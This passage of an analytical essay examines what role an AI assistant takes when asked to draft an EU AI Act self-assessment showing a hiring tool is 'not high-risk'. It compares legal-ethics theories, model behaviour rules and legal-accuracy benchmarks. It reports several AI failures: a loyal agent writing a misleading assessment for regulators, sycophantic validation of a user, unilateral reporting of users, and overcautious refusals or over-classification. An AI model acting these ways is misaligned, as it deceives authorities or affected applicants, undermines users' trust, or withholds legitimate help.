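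The regulations give no percentage for the two lower standards, and practitioners' figures vary. An older standard for preparers, "realistic possibility", had an official figure of about one in three, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 26 CFR 1.6694-2*. Tax lawyers also write opinions at other levels. Wood LLP's *Reasonable Basis Underdog* lists "not frivolous" at the bottom and "should" and "will" at the top.

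A taxpayer can take a weak position honestly by disclosing it. Wood LLP's *Tax Return Disclosures* explains that the taxpayer points the position out to the tax authority because it is weak, and in return can avoid a penalty if the authority rejects it.

EU law doesn't grade arguments about risk classes this way, but the grades help to sort the company's arguments. If recruiters still see each flagged application in its usual place, the argument for exempting the licence checker probably has something like substantial authority, because the Commission's examples give it real support even though other passages count against it. It is hard to tell whether that argument is more likely than not to succeed. If the checker hides flagged applications, the argument probably falls below a reasonable basis, because the Act lists filtering applications as a high-risk use. The argument that the scoring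 tool is merely preparatory is weaker still.

Under tax-style rules, an adviser could help the company claim the exemption for the first version of the checker without drawing attention to the dispute. If the claim had only a reasonable basis, the company would have to disclose it. The AI Act has no form for such a disclosure, so a company that wanted to warn the authority would have to write to it.

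The tax grades may also be too lenient for this purpose. A position with a 40% chance of success is more likely wrong than right. If it is wrong, the taxpayer may avoid a penalty but still owes the tax. An applicant screened out by a wrongly classified tool has no comparable way to get the job back. In addition, the AI Act's documentation duty concerns providers who consider their system not high-risk, and someone who gives that conclusion a 40% chance hardly believes it. An adviser could honestly call such a position arguable, but writing "the checker is not high-risk" without qualification would understate the risk class.

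### Is the lawyer responsible for what the client does?

The professional rules leave open whether a lawyer shares moral responsibility for harm that a client lawfully causes. For example, a lawyer might correctly advise that the company may be able to use the AI Act's grace period for systems already on sale to keep the scoring tool free of the high-risk duties. The plan is legal, but applicants would go without the protections those duties give them.

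Stephen Pepper, an American law professor, defends the lawyer who helps. *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986) argues roughly as follows:

1. Law is a public good that people use for their own purposes, for example by making contracts or forming companies.
2. It is morally good for people to be able to choose and pursue their own purposes.
3. In a society with so much law, people often can't do this without access to the law.
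4. Most people get that access only through a lawyer.
5. A lawyer who refuses lawful requests on moral grounds therefore puts the lawyer's conscience in control of the client's choices.

Pepper warns that such screening would amount to rule by an "oligarchy of lawyers". On this view, the company's lawyer should explain the grace period and help the company use it. The lawyer may discuss the morality of the plan, but the decision belongs to the client.

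The philosopher David Luban replied in *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986) that Pepper confuses the value of choosing with the value of what someone chooses. It is good that people decide for themselves whether to lie, but that doesn't make a lie good or oblige anyone to help with it. People restrain one another all the time by refusing to cooperate. In Aristophanes' *Lysistrata*, which gives the paper its title, women refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war. Luban sees no reason why lawyers should give up the power to refuse. This seems to be the strongest objection to Pepper, whose best answer is that a lawyer, unlike a friend, controls access to the law.

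Pepper recognised another difficulty when "the law" means whatever officials will enforce. A factory's lawyer may know that inspectors rarely visit and usually let a first violation go with a warning. Telling the client this gives access to the law as it is enforced, but also encourages the client to break the law as written. The company's lawyer would face the same problem if the head of product asked how often authorities check self-assessments.

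Luban's own position, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), starts from the premise that people are ordinarily responsible for harm they help to cause. He argues that a professional role can excuse a harmful act only if a duty of the role requires the act, the role needs that duty, the institution needs the role, and the institution is morally good. Because each justification depends on the next, the excuse can be no stronger than the case for the institution.

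For lawyers the institution is the adversary system, in which each side argues its own case before a neutral judge. Luban thinks this system is strongly justified in criminal defence, where it protects individuals against the state. Elsewhere he finds only a pragmatic justification, that it works about as well as the alternatives and would be hard to replace. He concludes that the system can't excuse serious harm to others in civil matters. A lawyer who shared this view would raise the applicants' interests with the company and might refuse to help with the grace period.

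Moral disagreement is the hardest problem for Luban. One lawyer may think scoring software treats applicants more fairly than tired recruiters do, while another thinks it entrenches discrimination. Whether the company gets help would then depend on which lawyer it hired. Luban could answer that the company can find another lawyer, but then the refusal protects no applicants. If every lawyer refused, the company would lose an option the legislature gave it.

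W. Bradley Wendel, also an American law professor, starts from such disagreement in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010). People disagree in good faith about justice but still need common rules. Democratic lawmaking gives them rules through a procedure that treats them as equals, so the resulting law deserves respect. Wendel concludes that lawyers should protect their clients' legal entitlements and not simply whatever their clients want. A lawyer who disliked the grace period should still help the company use it, because the legislature granted it, but should not help the company rely on a reading of the exemption that the law doesn't reasonably support.

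But an unclear law doesn't create a clear entitlement. The licence checker may or may not be exempt, and fidelity to law doesn't seem to decide which. Wendel answers that lawyers can recognise some readings of a law as unreasonable even when it has no single correct reading. That rules out the claim that the scoring tool does not evaluate applicants, but it doesn't rule out either reading of the licence checker. The lawyer can then honestly present either reading as reasonable, though not as settled.

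The three writers would disagree much more about the grace period than about a false self-assessment, because even Pepper, who gives the client the most freedom, defends a lawyer's help only when the client's conduct is lawful.

### When nobody argues the other side

People usually defend one-sided argument on the assumption that someone will answer it. According to the preamble that ACC reprints, when the opposing party is well represented, a lawyer can argue zealously and still "assume that justice is being done". A company's self-assessment usually has no opposing party. The applicants never see it, and the company that wants the low risk class also chooses the class, so if its lawyer leaves out the passage on selection criteria, nobody else will supply it.

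The Model Rules treat routine reports to regulators differently from courtroom argument. Rule 3.9 extends many of an advocate's duties to official hearings before agencies and legislatures, but a comment excludes routine compliance with reporting requirements, such as filing income-tax returns. Rule 4.1, on truthful statements, covers that work instead. A self-assessment that a company keeps for the authorities is more like a tax return than a submission at a hearing.

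It also resembles an evaluation under Rule 2.3, in which a lawyer examines a client's affairs for someone else's use, sometimes because a government agency requires it. The lawyer must describe any material limits on the examination. If the company didn't let its lawyer see the ranking code, for instance, the evaluation would have to mention that. Under the comments, a lawyer defending a client against fraud charges should not normally evaluate the same transaction for others. An advocate's loyalty to one side makes the evaluation less useful to its readers.

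The company could reply that it does have a judge, because a regulator may review the assessment later. On this view, the assessment is the company's opening argument in a dispute that the regulator can take up at any time, so it may fairly favour the company. The threat of fines gives the company a reason not to go too far.

The strength of this reply depends on how often authorities review the claims. Suppose 100 providers each claim an exemption with a 40% chance of being right. About 60 of the claims will be wrong. If authorities examine five at random, they will find about three of the wrong ones, and the other 57 will stand. In practice, authorities would choose suspicious cases and should do better than chance. But they need grounds for suspicion, and the public register no longer includes the provider's reasons. By the time a review begins, employers may have used the tool on thousands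 of applicants, and the authority may also rely on the company's own account of how the tool works.

Tax law has already rejected a similar argument, that the tax authority may audit a return and correct any mistake. Under the tax regulations published on eCFR, the chance that a return won't be audited is irrelevant to whether a position has substantial authority or a reasonable basis. The regulation for preparers, as reproduced by Tax Notes, applies the same principle to the "more likely than not" standard, so an adviser has to judge a position as if someone will examine it.

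Once a review has begun, the lawyer can argue hard for a lower class for the licence checker, even if the lawyer expects to lose, while keeping the facts straight. The authority can then test the company's argument, and a court may eventually decide between them. If the original assessment described the checker fully and acknowledged the passage on selection criteria, the lawyer won't have to explain why the company omitted either.

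## What role the assistant should take

The professional rules assume a licensed human adviser who can question the client and inspect the product. An AI assistant doesn't fit that description, so its developer has to decide what role it should take. There are serious arguments for five roles, and each leads to a different reply when the head of product asks for an assessment in which the applicant-scoring tool "comes out as not high-risk".

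| Role | What the head of product receives |
|---|---|
| Loyal agent | The assessment as ordered, argued as persuasively as possible |
| Source of information | An explanation of Article 6 and its exemption, with no view on the tool |
| Refuser | A refusal and a suggestion to see a lawyer |
| Candid adviser | The view that the tool is high-risk, then help with any lawful way forward |
| Law-following agent | Help within the law, but no part in breaking it, whoever gives the order |

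### The loyal agent

The case for a loyal agent starts from the user's freedom. The company signs the self-assessment and pays the fine if it is wrong, so the company should decide what goes into it. It also knows its product much better than the assistant does. It may have respectable reasons for disliking the rule, and a loyal agent takes no side on whether the rule is good. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for overregulation and for requiring too much of high-risk systems.

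OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, accepts part of this reasoning. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why. OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

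Unlike a business plan, a self-assessment also informs an authority that took no part in the conversation. An assistant acting as the user's loyal agent can write a misleading self-assessment in good conscience only if someone else will find the errors.

### Do regulators find the errors?

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have it audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer applies the test to its own tool, much as a provider applies Article 6(3).

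For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer posts nothing if it uses no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the law. The 18 employers that published audits may be the only ones of the 391 that used covered tools, or they may be 18 of 180, in which case nine out of ten broke the law. An outsider can't tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also noticed that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios, which compare one group's selection rate with that of the most successful group, above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with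 bad results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had received two complaints about such tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the department.

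The word "potential" matters because the auditors had much the same public evidence as the students and could not settle which tools the law covered. New York's experience also can't be used to predict Europe's, because the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation are far below the AI Act's maximums, and the Act requires providers to document their reasoning. But an authority needs grounds for suspicion to use Article 80, and New York's regulator, which relied mainly on complaints, had very few. Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them. A developer therefore shouldn't assume, when designing an assistant, that a regulator will correct what it writes.

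### Information without a verdict

An assistant could avoid responsibility for the conclusion by explaining the Act and leaving the head of product, or a lawyer, to apply it. This respects the user's right to decide and suits an adviser who has seen only some of the facts.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) describes a similar role for legal, medical and financial questions. It asks models to inform the user without "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and to add a short disclaimer or recommend a professional. This is a developer-level default, so a company building a legal product on OpenAI's models can change it.

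The accompanying examples allow models to say a great deal. When a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, the model should decline to recommend it but offer to set out the case for and against. A reply that only disclaims expertise counts as a violation. When a user gets dizzy on standing up, the model may explain that the typical cause is orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure, but may not say "You have orthostatic hypotension." By analogy, the assistant could write that tools that score and rank applicants are typically high-risk, but would avoid saying "Your tool is high-risk."

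That distinction does little for the scoring tool. If the assistant mentions that the Commission classes a nearly identical ranking tool as high-risk, the head of product can effectively infer the verdict. If it leaves the example out to stay neutral, it withholds the most useful information available. A neutral list of the four conditions may be worse than no list for a user who wants a particular answer, because they can pick "preparatory task" and stop reading. The role works better for the licence checker, where the sources support both conclusions.

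Lawyers are struggling with the same boundary. An interviewee in Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI tools are making it trickier to navigate the line* wants much clearer frameworks for what counts as practising law, whether a human or an AI does it. OpenAI's usage policy, which is separate from the Model Spec, forbids using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, OpenAI said this rule had not changed how its models behave. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told the outlet that the aim was to shift responsibility to the user. A small company could therefore get a detailed legal answer from the model but, under the terms, bear the risk of using it.

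A written default also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), which audited 16 models against their developers' published rules, gave OpenAI's gpt-4.1 an average adherence score of 79%, with lower scores on regulated advice. Newer models have since replaced gpt-4.1.

### The refuser

A lawsuit in Illinois offers a concrete case for the refusal argument. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability dispute with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the settlement, and he declined because she had signed a release. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT drafted the motion and that dozens of filings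 followed in two lawsuits. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, it accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence and asks the court to order the company to stop doing so in Illinois. These remain one party's allegations.

In March 2026, the Stanford post called for hard-coded refusals of tailored legal conclusions. The proposal assumes that applying law to someone's own case is reserved for licensed people, and that a sycophantic model will drift from explaining a rule to advocating for the user. A fixed rule also has the advantage that no user instruction can override it.

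The later post divides that slide into four stages:

1. The assistant tailors an explanation to the user's facts.
2. It applies the law to the user's situation.
3. It changes its assessment because of the conclusion the user wants.
4. It recommends action or produces a legal document.

The head of product skips to the fourth stage and, in the same sentence, applies the pressure that belongs to the third. An assistant that refused at the second stage would never write the false assessment.

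It would also turn away the maker of the CV converter, who needs someone to confirm that converting file formats is exempt. A large company can ask its own lawyers, but a firm of six people may guess, and a wrong guess could lead it to take on duties it doesn't have or miss ones it does. A refusal prevents the assistant's mistakes but not the ones such firms would make alone, so the two should be compared. Stanford Law School acknowledges this problem. For people who can't afford a lawyer, a personalised explanation is the only legal help readily available, and a refusal at the second stage blocks it.

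The post therefore keeps the hard refusals but moves them later, and it sets two triggers for greater caution. When the assistant is about to make an individual recommendation or produce a document for filing or signature, it should slow down, ask for missing facts, separate the user's claims from what is in the record, raise counterarguments and calibrate its confidence. When the user mentions facts such as a deadline, criminal exposure, an adverse final judgment or an existing lawyer, it should stop and send the user to counsel.

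The slower procedure would improve almost any self-assessment, but it is hard to accept the post's claim that none of its steps amounts to a conclusion about the user's case. An assistant that has raised the Commission's ranking example and calibrated its confidence must be confident of some conclusion, presumably that the tool is high-risk. The second trigger also seems too broad for regulatory work. The AI Act's high-risk duties have a start date, so an assistant that applied the trigger literally would send away nearly every provider who asks about them.

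The law also limits the assistant's role. Illinois defines legal practice broadly, to include advice that requires legal knowledge, but the rules differ elsewhere, including among EU countries. An assistant that applied Illinois's rules everywhere would refuse to help companies in places where the law may allow it.

### The request under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI bases refusal on an unlawful purpose, not on whether the advice is tailored. The October 2025 Model Spec forbids OpenAI's models to facilitate illicit behaviour, including by improving a plan that the user supplies. Neither developers nor users can override this root-level rule. In the examples, the correct response depends on what the user reveals. A model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but must refuse if the user reveals that they want to build one. If the intent is unclear and nothing else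 forbids the task, the model should typically assume good intentions and comply. It must never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

A sincere user could write "Make it come out as not high-risk", so the request does not reveal an illicit purpose. Under OpenAI's wording, the assistant should therefore help without interrogating the user about motives. It can still ask whether the software scores or ranks people, because the answer changes the risk class whatever the motive. Assuming good intentions also means assuming that the company wants an assessment that would pass an inspection, which a false one would not.

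Suppose the head of product then writes, "We know it's high-risk, so leave out the score and nobody will notice." This makes the purpose clear, so the assistant should decline to draft the document, though it may explain the consequences or suggest a lawful alternative. It should also decline if the user pastes in a finished draft and asks for better grammar. OpenAI lets models translate and edit sensitive text that users provide, but that permission doesn't override the ban on illicit help.

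The Model Spec gives an example of a model doing only part of a task. A user looking for a flatmate asks for a classified advert that excludes white people. The model should write the advert without the racial exclusion and tell the user why. Similarly, an assistant could describe the scoring tool accurately for the self-assessment but decline to claim that the tool is not high-risk.

Another part of the framework is more favourable to the loyal agent. OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that a user can override by explicit instruction, reasoning that this keeps the change of stance transparent. The head of product's order is arguably such an instruction, but it is transparent only to the person who gave it. The authority that later reads the assessment has no way of knowing that somebody ordered its conclusion. The user's permission can justify a one-sided brief labelled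 as a brief, but it can't sensibly extend to deceiving a third party.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least three times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly concerned teenagers, while the August 2026 update also clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises, such as a user's claim that a scoring tool only organises files. The version of 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of people affected and adherence to professional norms. The assistant would therefore also consider the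 job applicants, although they are not its users.

The reorganisation may matter less than it appears to. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged. But he noticed a new warning against getting around a prohibition by delegating the task, which matters for assistants that can pass work to other agents.

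### The law-following agent

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents (systems that can do computer work as well as human experts) should themselves obey a broad set of laws and be loyal to their users only within those laws. This goes further than a rule against illicit requests. The paper also calls for legislatures to place legal duties directly on AI agents, which can be done without giving them rights.

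The argument starts from how law restrains organisations today. An executive who wants to commit a crime usually needs employees, who can refuse, partly because they may be prosecuted themselves. An AI agent trained only for loyalty has no such reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". They also point out that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language, so nobody needs to translate statutes into computer code first.

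Suppose the assistant in the hiring case is acting for the company, with access to the EU database and instructions to register the scoring tool as exempt. A loyal agent would submit the form, but a law-following agent would decline because submitting it would help the company escape duties that apply.

The proposal depends on the agent knowing what the law requires. It can know this well enough for the scoring tool. But an agent that puts the licence checker's odds of exemption at 45% could refuse to register it, and so decide a question that belongs to the courts. A developer could avoid this by having the agent refuse only when a position has no reasonable legal support. The company could then argue openly against the Commission's reading, though the agent would make some registrations that turn out to be wrong.

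O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on high-stakes settings, above all government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Misjudging a system's risk class under a product rule is fairly far from those concerns. Their argument applies most clearly when a company wants an agent to deceive an authority, and much less when the company has simply misread Article 6.

### The candid adviser

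A candid adviser gives its real assessment, even when it is unwelcome, and then keeps helping. It would tell the head of product that the scoring tool is high-risk, and could then work on a version without scores, plan for the December 2027 deadline or write the best honest argument for the licence checker. This role draws on the lawyer's duty of candid advice, which assumes that people make better decisions when they understand their position and that the decision remains theirs.

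In a passage of the latest Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly wants its models to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences without treating a prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz summarises this as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. That approach suits lawful choices of product and strategy by the user's company, but it does not require the assistant to write the false sentence.

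An assistant that explains why the score makes the tool high-risk also tells a dishonest company what to hide. This risk is real but small, because the Act and the Commission's examples are public, and anyone who sells ranking software to recruiters already knows what it does. The assistant would give a dishonest company more help by predicting which omissions an inspector would miss, and it can refuse to do that without becoming any less useful to honest companies.

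A more serious objection is that an adviser can be confident and wrong. If the assistant often misjudges risk classes, its candid advice will spread those errors, and it might do less harm by only providing information or even by refusing to help. The choice of role therefore depends partly on how accurately models judge risk classes.

### How an assistant differs from a lawyer

A lawyer who doubts the "searchable list" description can ask for a demonstration or talk to the engineers. A chat assistant usually has only what the user says and uploads, so it should make its conclusion conditional on the facts it was given, such as whether the licence checker hides flagged applications. An agent with access to the source code and sales materials can check more, so it has less excuse for accepting a false description.

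The assistant also holds no licence. No bar association can discipline it, and a client who loses money on its advice can't bring an ordinary malpractice claim against it. Users may not realise how much of a lawyer's reliability comes from the threat of discipline or a lawsuit. Legal privilege mainly covers communications with lawyers, so a user's conversations with the assistant may be less protected and could end up in an authority's file.

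The largest difference is scale, because a lawyer answers one client while a developer sets a policy for everyone who sends a similar request. Suppose 1,000 providers of ranking tools send the head of product's eleven words, and 700 sincerely believe they are exempt, 250 aren't sure and 50 want a false document. The loyal agent gives all 1,000 a wrong assessment. The refuser denies the 50 their document but leaves the other 950 without an answer. The candid adviser gives the 950 a correct answer, if its assessment is sound, and gives the 50 very little they didn't already have. These numbers are invented, but the three roles would rank the same even if the numbers were very different, because honest and dishonest users both need the same correct classification and only the dishonest ones want it hidden.

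When many companies rely on the same model, their errors are also more likely to be correlated. Different lawyers will make somewhat different mistakes, some too strict and some too lenient, but a model that wrongly accepts the "preparatory task" argument will accept it for every company that asks. Regulators may then take the repeated reasoning for settled industry practice. On the other hand, a developer that discovers the mistake can, unlike a bar association, correct it for everyone at once.

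### Should the assistant report the user?

The best argument for letting the assistant alert an authority is that it may be the only outsider who knows a self-assessment is false, if regulators seldom discover false self-assessments and applicants never see them.

The main argument against reporting users suspected of evasion is that most reports could be wrong. Suppose 100,000 conversations about risk classes include 1,000 real attempts at evasion. An assistant that recognises 90% of these and wrongly suspects 2% of the other users would send 900 justified reports and 1,980 unjustified ones. It would be accusing innocent companies in more than two-thirds of its reports, based on facts it could not verify. Users would soon withhold details needed for good advice, and honest companies with awkward facts would have the most to lose.

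The published rules of two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both discourage a model from contacting outsiders on its own initiative. OpenAI tells its models to treat private content as confidential when in doubt. In one Model Spec example, a frightened user has a stranger outside the house. The model should tell the user to call the emergency services, and OpenAI labels a reply in which the model contacts the police itself "overstepping". That user is a possible victim, so the example doesn't settle what a model should do about a wrongdoer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses wrongdoing directly. It says an AI might in principle be right to expose severe misconduct, but that Claude should basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because its judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes would be serious and society has no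 arrangements for handling such reports.

An assistant that doesn't report can still refuse to take part. It should not register the tool falsely, alter logs or lie to an inspector who questions it. A company can also authorise reports in advance, for instance by having its internal assistant refer doubtful classifications to the compliance department. If the user is a potential whistleblower, such as an engineer at the company who asks what to do about a false self-assessment, the assistant can explain that Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches. The engineer, who knows the facts, then decides whether to report.

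### "They'll just use another model"

A user who can't get the false assessment from one assistant can try another, or run an open-weight model that no developer monitors. If the assessment will be written anyway, refusing seems to achieve nothing except losing a customer.

This objection largely holds for determined users, but many people who ask for a particular result haven't considered that it might be wrong. Some of them will change course when they hear why the tool is high-risk. An assistant that gives candid advice also gives users less reason to leave than one that refuses, because it leaves out only the false parts and offers help with everything else.

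A company that is told its tool is high-risk and then looks for another assistant to write the opposite will find it harder to claim an honest mistake under Article 80. The availability of other assistants may reduce the difference a refusal makes, but it doesn't make the help innocent, just as a lawyer who drafts a fraudulent document isn't excused by the fact that another lawyer would have done it.

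Competition is a more durable problem. In the Model Spec, OpenAI relies on market pressure to discourage application developers from restricting their users too much. The same pressure could favor a developer whose assistant reliably produces the risk class the customer wants, particularly if the harm falls on job applicants who aren't customers. A developer that alone refuses to offer such an assistant can only accept losing some business. Legal duties like those O'Keefe and colleagues propose would remove part of the lenient developer's advantage, though they would do little about an open-weight model running on the customer's own computers.

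## How reliably AI models judge legal risk

Candid advice about a risk class helps a company only if the advice is usually right. Researchers also have to measure a model's accuracy first without a user who wants a particular answer, so they can tell how much that user's wishes change the result.

To judge legal risk reliably, a model must know the rule, cite authority that exists, apply the rule to the facts, and state a level of confidence that matches how often it is right. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, an assistant could recite Article 6(3) of the AI Act and still wrongly call the applicant-scoring tool "preparatory". It could also form a sensible view of the licence checker, whose exemption is debatable, but present that view as certain.

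### Knowing the rule

Good models know the AI Act fairly well. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested three general-purpose systems and five purpose-built assistants on 110 open-ended questions about the Act. For each question, an expert listed up to five points that a correct answer had to contain, and OpenAI's gpt-5.4 marked the answers against the list. With web search, gpt-5.5 covered 94.4% of the points and answered 89.1% of the questions completely. OpenAI has since released newer models.

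Only two of the five purpose-built assistants beat all the general-purpose systems overall, and the weakest gave complete answers to 62.7% of the questions. Yet the answers passed 99.2% of the checks on professional tone, so a user could not have told the good assistants from the bad ones by their tone.

The systems were better at finding the right article than the right paragraph. With web search, gpt-5.5 cited 99.1% of the expected articles and annexes, but only 89.7% of the expected references when the paragraph also had to match. This matters for Article 6, which contains both the rules that make a system high-risk and the exemption from them. A self-assessment that cites only "Article 6" could be relying on either.

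Virgolin and colleagues used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, so their results don't show whether the systems have information about the July amendment. A study of Thai law suggests how an outdated text can affect an answer. For *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) turned decisions of three Thai courts into exam-style questions. They gave 13 open-weight models either the law in force when the court decided or today's text. With the wrong version, the models scored 0.45 points lower on the Thai bar's ten-point scale if an amendment had changed the rule at issue, but no lower if it had changed only the wording.

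The models cited nearly the same sections either way, so a reader who checked only section numbers would have missed the problem. Similarly, an assistant trained on the original AI Act could cite the right article but still give the head of product the original August 2026 deadline for hiring tools.

The Thai study also compared 33 models, including several released in autumn 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of ten from memory and 7.78 with a search tool. The open-weight models scored between 0.95 and 3.92 from memory. Most models scored higher with the search tool, but six did slightly worse, mainly because they seldom or never used it. A company that runs a small model on its own computers therefore can't assume that connecting it to a legal database will make up for what the model doesn't know.

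### Citing real authority

The best models now almost never invent sections of law. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law from memory, and all of them existed. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 it cited. At the other extreme, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model from Nvidia, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) found that such rates depend partly on the database used for checking, because an incomplete database can make a real source look invented. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out citations they could not confirm or rule out using their database.

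Progress on citing court cases accurately has been less steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from 2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so current rates may differ, but the results show that a newer model doesn't necessarily invent fewer citations.

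Invented citations also keep reaching the courts. Prominent law firms were still filing them in April 2026, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. The tracker counts the cases that came to light, so it is a poor measure of the error rate per document.

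In 933 of those matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. This error seems more likely than fabrication in a self-assessment. An assistant probably won't make up a Commission example about hiring, but it might cite the exempt CV database to argue that a tool that ranks applicants is exempt too. The example is real, and a hurried reader might not notice that it concerns software that doesn't produce scores.

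Demir tested for a similar mistake using CaseHOLD, a collection of American court passages in which a model must choose what a cited case decided from five options. Demir replaced the correct option with a wrong one in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added "none of these" to every list. On the altered questions, six general-purpose models still chose a wrong option instead of "none of these" between 38% and 86% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and OpenAI's old GPT-4o-mini did worst. Most of the six were cheap models, which Demir ran with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. But a drafter with no supportive authority could easily make the same error by picking whichever example looks closest.

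Specialised legal research tools are supposed to prevent these errors by searching a curated collection of law. In an older Stanford study that Demir recounts, commercial tools still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The products have changed since then, and there is little independent evidence on the current versions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research, found that evaluations appear slowly and each covers particular tools and tasks. Meanwhile, LexisNexis advertises surveys of all fifty US states' laws that finish "in minutes", according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026). Users of these tools still have to read the sources. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

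AI can help with the checking too, but not reliably enough to replace a human reader. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether GPT-5, which has also since been replaced, could find them with access to legal databases. It caught 84.4% of the errors but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, and it raised many false alarms.

### Choosing the risk class

A model that is given the right law can still apply it wrongly. In one part of the Thai study, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave each model the exact sections the court had used. The proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and the open-weight models in 39% to 79%. The facts came from finished court cases, but a provider's description of its own product will often be less complete than those facts.

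Classification under the AI Act is hard for people too. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners, calls it "far from straightforward". The most direct test of whether a model can do it is *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), by Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues. They turned the Act's rules on prohibited and high-risk systems into flowcharts of yes-or-no questions and wrote a separate prompt for each of the four risk levels. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b followed these prompts to write 339 short scenarios, each giving a system's type, its intended use, its input data and the field it operates in. The correct answer for each scenario is in effect the risk level its prompt asked for.

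Davvetas and colleagues then tested one system, a small model from the French company Mistral that could look up articles of the Act. The table shows its results. Precision is the share of scenarios the system assigned to a given level that belonged there. Recall is the share of scenarios belonging to a level that the system correctly identified. The F1 score combines the two.

| Risk level | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
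|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The system missed about ten of the 86 high-risk scenarios, and it is unclear from the scores whether it rated those too low or as prohibited. Its main weakness was excessive caution. It recognised only 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios and rated the other 70 or so too high, apparently as limited risk in most cases. An assistant that erred in the same way would probably classify the scoring tool correctly, but could wrongly tell the maker of a harmless product that it has legal duties.

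These results warrant a lot of caution. They come from one model, which can't represent the field, and Mistral has since released a newer small model. Some scenarios also have no clear answer. For example, a system that manipulates social media to influence voting could be either high-risk or prohibited. Davvetas and colleagues based their limited-risk class partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems, so some of the apparent confusion may come from the labels. They say legal experts still need to validate the scenarios.

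The scores also combine cases that depend on the Article 6(3) exemption with those that don't. A model could score well by flagging scenarios that mention recruitment and still misclassify a CV converter.

### Leniency when nobody asks for it

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) shows whether models lean toward the company. It asked ten models how likely it was that an AI system complied with the Act's high-risk requirements.

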